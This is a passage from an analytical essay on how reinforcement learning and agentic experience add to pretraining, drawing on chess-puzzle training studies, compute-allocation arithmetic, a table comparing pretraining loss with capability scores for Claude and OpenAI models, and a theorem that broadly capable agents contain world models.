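even though the model could already solve the problem. Ruling out selection would require problems that the model cannot solve before training, even in thousands of attempts.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the changes more closely in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* by using chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them to consider several lines of play, and then trained them by reinforcement learning on puzzles. When the model plays the correct move, it receives the opponent's reply. A wrong move ends the episode, and the model earns a reward only if it completes the whole solution. The puzzles therefore include both actions and observations, although the opponent's replies are scripted.

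On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder ones, it also raised some correct moves from below 5% probability into the top three. "Selection" describes that change poorly, since the model had almost never played those moves. Training also strengthened wrong moves more often on the harder puzzles. Average success rose in every run, but for the larger models the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts barely changed and sometimes fell. Composer 2 is a far larger model with different tools and tasks, so the reason for its better result is unclear.

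### What pretraining adds to experience

Pretraining text already records many interventions and their results, and Lampinen and colleagues showed that a model can learn from records alone how to experiment.

This is an objection to the stronger claim that a model with little experience of acting must know little about the consequences of actions. It does not show that the model learned much by acting. If anything, a model that learns more from other people's interventions has less left to learn from its own. But the records of those interventions are incomplete, because people tend to publish the fix that worked. For example, daVinci-Dev's reconstructed pull requests contained no unsuccessful searches. The records also omit the mistakes that a particular model tends to make.

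Chess games are an extreme case, because they consist entirely of recorded actions and the replies to them. Shen and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens of games. At four tokens per move, that is about 13.5 billion moves. They found that the better a model predicted these moves, the better it solved puzzles after reinforcement learning. They summarise the relationship as

score = f(pretraining loss) + slope × (log₁₀ of reinforcement learning compute − log₁₀ of a reference amount)

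where f is a curve that rises as the pretraining loss falls. At the largest amount of reinforcement learning, the rank correlation between pretraining loss and the final score was −0.99. The slope, which is the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, was also steeper for models with more pretraining (a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens).

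We cannot neatly divide a model's final ability into a part from pretraining and a part from reinforcement learning. In a made-up example, a model with little pretraining gains 4 points from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and a model with more pretraining gains 6. A hundredfold increase then adds 8 points for the first model and 12 for the second. The extra 4 points depend on both kinds of training, so assigning them to either one would be arbitrary.

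Cursor found a similar link in coding. It continued pretraining a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model for three different lengths of time, then trained each version with the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better also earned higher rewards.

Shen and colleagues also looked for the best split of a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Their fitted formula gives about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million, each at a larger budget. Pretraining mattered most when compute was scarce, because a weak model has few successes to learn from.

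These shares are in operations, so the earlier conversion of 6 to 8 operations per token applies approximately. At a 5% share, there are about 0.04 reinforcement learning tokens for each pretraining token, and at 32% about 0.35:

(0.32 ÷ 0.68) × (6 ÷ 8) ≈ 0.35

Even if a developer divided its compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning in the best way, pretraining tokens would outnumber reinforcement learning tokens by roughly 3 to 25 times. A low ratio of reinforcement learning tokens to pretraining tokens can therefore result from a good division of compute, and doesn't necessarily mean that reinforcement learning had little effect. However, the ratios for Rufus-Air are far lower than the best division would produce.

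The chess results may not carry over to general agents, because the games and the puzzles involve the same skill, while most web text has little to do with repairing software. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model, but without tools. They also warn that the relationship between pretraining and the slope holds only before scores start to level off.

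### Capability gains at nearly equal loss

A model may learn more per token from its own errors than from other people's text. After a mistake, an agent faces a situation it created, such as a half-finished edit or a misread file, and pretraining text may contain few examples of how to recover. By trying to recover, the agent directly practices a skill it will need again.

A small number of tokens can have a large effect. DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved greatly at mathematics after training in which it generated less than 0.5% as many tokens as its pretraining corpus contained, but that training covered only reasoning.

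OpenAI and Anthropic have published broader figures. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed using pretraining loss to compare developers' progress and set shared safety standards. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's losses and argued that a limit based on loss alone would overlook gains from reinforcement learning. The examples in the table come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's article. The scores use Anthropic's internal index of general capability.

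| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 is large. For a rough sense of scale, GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch AI's public index, and Claude Fable 5, released more than three years later, scores 162. Anthropic adapted its own index from the public one and added many internal benchmarks, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, so scores on the two are not directly comparable.

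GPT-4o and o3 differ in loss by only 0.002. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, so this difference is about one month of progress. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Better prediction of text therefore cannot explain o3's lead. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

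These figures are strong evidence that a small amount of reinforcement learning doesn't imply a small effect, but they don't show how much the models learned by acting. Neither company reports how much of its gains came from reasoning and how much from tool use. The 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 and the 6.5 points between o1 and o3 can't be treated as the separate effects of reasoning and acting. Although o3 could use tools, it also had ten times the training compute of o1 on OpenAI's chart, and some of that may have gone into reasoning without tools. Similarly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's first model with an option to reason at length before answering, so some of its gains may have come from reasoning.

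Other changes could also have contributed, such as fine-tuning on examples from people or other models, or longer reasoning, which uses more compute on each answer. Base models with equal losses may also differ in ability. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's argument that a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse without making the model weaker. OpenAI measured its losses on text from its own codebase, so they may not reflect everything its models learned from other subjects.

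The comparisons also describe an earlier period. Since about February 2026, OpenAI's loss has fallen by roughly 0.156 a year, seven times as fast as before, so pretraining may account for a larger share of the progress in newer models than it did between GPT-4o and o3.

### What success at many goals implies

Researchers can test what an agent is able to do instead of counting its experience. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens, David Abel and colleagues proved that an agent able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices.

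The proof works by offering the agent choices that reveal its expectations. Suppose that clearing a cache repairs a broken build with probability 0.7, and that the agent can repeat the experiment 100 times from the same starting point. The observer asks it to achieve either of two goals, and its first action commits it to one of them:

- The repair works at most k times in 100
- The repair works more than k times in 100

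A capable agent picks the more likely goal, which is "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. It switches near k = 70, so the observer can estimate the probability of a repair as about 0.7. Repeating this procedure for every state, action and result recovers the agent's predictions for the whole environment, even if the agent never states them.

The theorem makes several assumptions about the environment:

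- It has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The agent always has at least two possible actions.
- The probabilities of the results do not change over time.
- The agent can eventually get from any state to any other.

It also makes a demanding assumption about the agent. For every goal made up of at most n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of a result, the error in the recovered probability is then at most

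√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.23 for an agent that can achieve goals of 10 steps, 0.07 for 100 steps and 0.02 for 1,000 steps. There is no guaranteed maximum for an agent that can achieve only single-step goals, because it can succeed without representing how likely each result is.

The formula contains no term for the amount of training data or the number of actions. An agent that meets the conditions has a predictive model whether it took a thousand actions in training or a billion. The theorem doesn't guarantee such a model for an agent that took a billion actions but succeeds at only a few kinds of task. Under the theorem, an agent's performance is therefore better evidence of what it knows about the consequences of its actions than either count is. If a language model can meet the conditions, the theorem also conflicts with Sutton's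 view that such models learn only what a person would say.

The theorem doesn't show where the knowledge came from. A model could have learned it entirely from text, so finding out what acting contributed would require comparing models with and without agentic training, tested on the same goals. Comparing agentic training with training on recordings of another agent's episodes would also help, because both include actions and observations, but the model chooses the actions only in agentic training.

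Real agents also don't meet the theorem's assumptions. A coding agent sees only the files it opens, websites change, and some deletions are permanent. The theorem requires success on all goals up to a given length, but benchmarks test only a small selection. When the goals are few, performance and predictive accuracy can diverge, as they did when Che and colleagues trained an agent on mismatched observations. A score on software repairs alone would therefore be weak evidence of a general predictive model, and success on many unfamiliar, multi-step goals would be stronger.
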